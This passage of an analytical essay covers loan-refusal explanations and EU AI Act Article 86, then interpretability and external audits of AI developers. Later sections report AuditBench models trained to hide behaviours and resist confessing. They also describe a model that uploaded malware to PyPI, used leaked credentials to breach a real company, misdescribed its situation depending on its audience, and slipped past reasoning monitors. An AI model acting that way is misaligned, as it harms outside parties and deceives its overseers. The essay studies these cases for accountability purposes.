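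| Fact | The refused applicant | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Income | −0.7 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Time at address | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

Compared with people who just passed, her largest shortfall was 0.2, on credit use, and she had none on time at her address. Compared with all applicants, her largest shortfall was 1.0, on time at her address. A letter based on either comparison would describe the model correctly. From the first she might conclude that she should pay down her debts, and from the second that she should stay where she is, but neither letter has to include how large a change would be enough. The Austrian case points towards a letter that states what would have changed the result, which would be more useful because it would include the size of the change.

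The federal consumer finance regulator said in its 2022 and 2023 guidance that lenders cannot avoid the duty to give reasons by using a model too complex for them to explain, or by ticking the nearest reason on a standard form. A lender with an opaque model therefore needs an explanation tool that can identify the actual reasons. Shanklin and colleagues' work on explanation tests suggests that the lender may have to choose between several defensible answers.

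These notices mainly help individual applicants. If a thousand people each receive a letter giving "length of residence" as a reason, none of them can tell whether the lender's use of that factor excludes recent immigrants more often than others. A regulator that compared results across groups, as Cofone and Strandburg propose, would be more likely to find out.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

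European law now contains a second right to an explanation, in Article 86 of the AI Act. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

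Article 86 also covers decisions that involve a human. A lender that has a loan officer approve each refusal may fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, but could still owe an explanation under Article 86. The explanation need not describe how the model works. The lender could say, for example, that the officer saw a score of 0.67, normally refuses anyone above 0.60, and found nothing in the file to justify an exception. This would tell the applicant where in the process to direct a complaint, but not necessarily why the model produced that score.

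Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a change in the law that summer makes its practical force uncertain. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems but kept the AI Act's general starting date, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which will apply to credit scoring and similar uses from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is outside those sections, among the remedies in the ninth chapter.

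However, the postponed sections include the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that until that rule applies, it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to delay her right to an explanation. Her reading fits the dates better, but a court may have to settle the question. Even if she wins, the lender will not yet have to meet the postponed documentation and record-keeping requirements, which would have made a good explanation easier to produce.

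Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on automated decisions, has published an argument that the article may therefore have limited practical effect, given the rights already in the GDPR. Article 86 will probably matter most for decisions in which a person took part, since the GDPR right tends not to cover them.

### What the forums needed

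The European judges wanted a faithful and usable description of how the agency had treated one person's data. The Houston court considered whether teachers could detect an error in their scores. The A-level students already had an account of the method and needed someone with the power to withdraw its results. None of these forums asked for a complete account from a secure standpoint, so Amoore is right that accountability doesn't depend on a clear-sighted account. But in the first two disputes, an incomplete account failed people because it left out something the institution or its supplier could have provided.

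An explanation was also of little use without a procedure for contesting the decision. Lyons and colleagues describe AI Now Institute reports which found that American states using automated systems had sometimes failed to tell people that a decision had been made, or how to appeal it. They also cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed the removal of content or a similar decision. Many had trouble finding out how to appeal, and some never got a response. In Lyons and colleagues' own study of 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation, people disagreed about what contesting an algorithmic decision involves, but generally thought it should require the same processes as contesting a human one.

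Some forums need to know more about causes. If a delivery drone injures somebody, the injured person may have to prove that the drone was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) examined hypothetical accidents involving drones, cleaning robots and robots in schools, and argued that even an expert with access to the documentation, training data and logs could struggle to prove fault or a defect. Opacity can therefore defeat a claim, because a court that cannot establish the cause may have no basis for awarding compensation.

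Lawmakers can respond by presuming that the system was at fault unless its maker shows otherwise, or by making whoever uses a dangerous system pay for the harm it causes, even if no one was careless. The injured person would then need much less of an explanation, and a company that couldn't explain its own system would bear the cost. These rules work better for injuries than for refused loans, because money can make up for much of the harm of an accident, while a refused applicant usually wants her application reconsidered. They also apply only after the harm has happened, so they are of limited help to outside reviewers of AI developers, who have to judge a risk in advance.

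## What interpretability adds when outsiders judge a developer's claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. A model is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions, and pervasive misalignment would affect its work in general rather than only in certain contexts. The claim covers everything the model might do, so tracing a single answer cannot settle it.

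Anthropic supports its claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely" with four others, about its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned ones on purpose, the training it used and its tests of the finished models. Each supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger claim depends on combining all four. Combining them justifies it only if they would not all fail for the same reason, and a model that was good at hiding its aims could make several of them fail at once. Interpretability is attractive because it might expose a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it.

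### Searching for planted secrets

Researchers measure how well a tool exposes hidden behaviour by playing an auditing game. They train a model to have such a behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one at Anthropic in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective, and later researchers reused several of their techniques. But results from a single model cannot show which tools work in general.

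In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All then received either milder or stricter training not to confess to the behaviour.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. A run succeeded if at least one guess was right.

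| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many scraps of text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of many of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| The auditor adds an "honesty" pattern to the target's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the target's internals, although they need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. Five tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Features from sparse dictionaries, the units that Anthropic's researchers traced in Haiku, gave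 little help with any kind of target.

These results come from tools used by one fairly small model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor could fail even when a tool produced good evidence, because it used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise or never turned it into a guess. A skilled person might do better with the same tool output. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that developers implant these behaviours with narrow training, and that nobody knows whether a tool that finds them would also find behaviours that arose unintentionally. For now, AuditBench gives outsiders more reason to ask for flexible ways to prompt a model than for access to its activations.

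### Internal evidence in risk reports

Anthropic has used interpretability in its own safety reports, mostly as supporting evidence. Its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 lists exploratory interpretability work under the claim that the model could not undermine its own assessment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, describes a more specific use. Researchers worried that the model might recognise tests and behave better in them, so they suppressed activation patterns linked to that recognition and ran the tests again.

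The model then misbehaved modestly more, mainly by going along with harmful instructions. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic concedes it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably detect misalignment a model shows only when it thinks a situation is real. The researchers also did not apply the method in their most realistic tests. Their main protection was monitoring the model's behavior in real work inside the company.

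OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches, all based on behaviour: fixed tests, observation of training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. In one of its studies, models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about how a test works, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, suppressing awareness of the test made behaviour worse. Tests can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so a developer can't correct the results simply by subtracting a margin.

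### What Claude Mythos 5 believed about the internet

In the most detailed example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking task against a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Throughout the exercise, the model mostly wrote that it was in a simulation.

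In July 2026 Anthropic accepted this explanation and described the incident as closer to an operational failure. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgement and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The evidence that changed its mind came largely from experiments on behaviour. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised real evidence in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model now wrote 88 per cent of the time that the target might be real, up from about 11 per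 cent, but it still targeted outside systems in about 45 per cent of reruns, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

Anthropic then examined the model's activations with natural language autoencoders and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The results "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful because the autoencoders can invent details and the lens scores only single words.

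Such agreement does not show that the model knew it was attacking real systems, and the investigators found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But it admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when they told it that no operator would read the answer, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. This suggests that its statements depended on the audience as well as the evidence, and finding this did not require examining the network's internals. The investigators also did not find a single cause in the model's training, and the audits before its release had not led them to expect anything this severe.

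Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than internal readings, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. This ranking is uncomfortable after the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model's written reasoning misled people. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning, they also missed the incident, because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that read activations directly would not depend on the model's written reasoning in the same way, which is a good reason to keep developing such tools even while their findings are weak.

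Anthropic published the transcript, so anyone can read what the model wrote. But checking the claim about the model's internal state requires its activations, which outsiders can get only with Anthropic's cooperation.

### METR's reviews

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

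Interpretability could affect this verdict only indirectly. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they saw any evidence from activations only as Anthropic described it. Their main reason for agreeing, that a model unable to carry out a complicated plan in secret is a limited danger, doesn't depend on such evidence. But that reason gets weaker as models become more capable, and developers will then need better evidence about what their models are inclined to do.

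Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed only some wording and a point of method. An unused veto can still affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

For a second review, in November, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews covered different risks, so the extra access may not explain the sharper disagreement, but it did let METR tell readers whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed.

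### Who may look, and what they may publish

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it now gives some outsiders access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, some of which would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

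Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for the others.

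| Assessor | Developer | Subject | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access covers that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it may talk to freely |
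| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four assessors whose assignment centres on interpretability, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI. It will publish some of them, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it does less to help outsiders check OpenAI's claims about them. At Anthropic, the exclusion of model architecture could also limit METR, since anyone tracing a computation needs to know how the parts of the network connect.

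Critics compared OpenAI's terms with chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

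Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. This is a sensible rule for a partial account because readers can at least learn where something is missing and who withheld it.

Outsiders also need time to use the access they get. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that two METR staff and another researcher investigated for a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, so some of their evidence about opaque models came from other opaque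 models. The researchers said these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### Absence and responsibility

If a reviewer with full access finds nothing wrong with a model, that is useful evidence that the model is safe, but far from proof. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models hide a dangerous behaviour, and the reviewer's method finds it 58 per cent of the time, the best rate in AuditBench, and never flags a harmless model. She would catch 58 of the dangerous models and pass the other 42 along with the 900 harmless ones. About 4.5 per cent of the models she passed would still be dangerous, down from 10 per cent before the audit.

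The method could do worse in practice than it did on AuditBench. Every model in the benchmark had a secret, and the auditor always made ten guesses, so the success rate does not measure how often the method would raise false alarms. A capable model might also hide its secret better than these did. Anthropic once trained a model to put faults into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. An auditor who read its activations in a single fresh session could describe them perfectly and find no sabotage, because the model would not be sabotaging anything in that session.

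A positive finding is more informative. It can give investigators a suspicion to test, as the weak readings from Mythos 5 did, or help confirm part of a mechanism, as the experiment with Dallas and Texas did. Investigators still have to find out who should have prevented the harm. In the PyPI incident, nobody could have learned from the model's activations that an outside partner built the exercise, that a misconfiguration connected it to the internet, that the instructions did not state which systems were off limits, or that the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models.

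METR can question a developer and publish a judgement, but in Bovens's terms someone else has to impose the consequences. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The state's attorney general blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Evidence for or against that is more likely to be in the company's messages and records than in its models.
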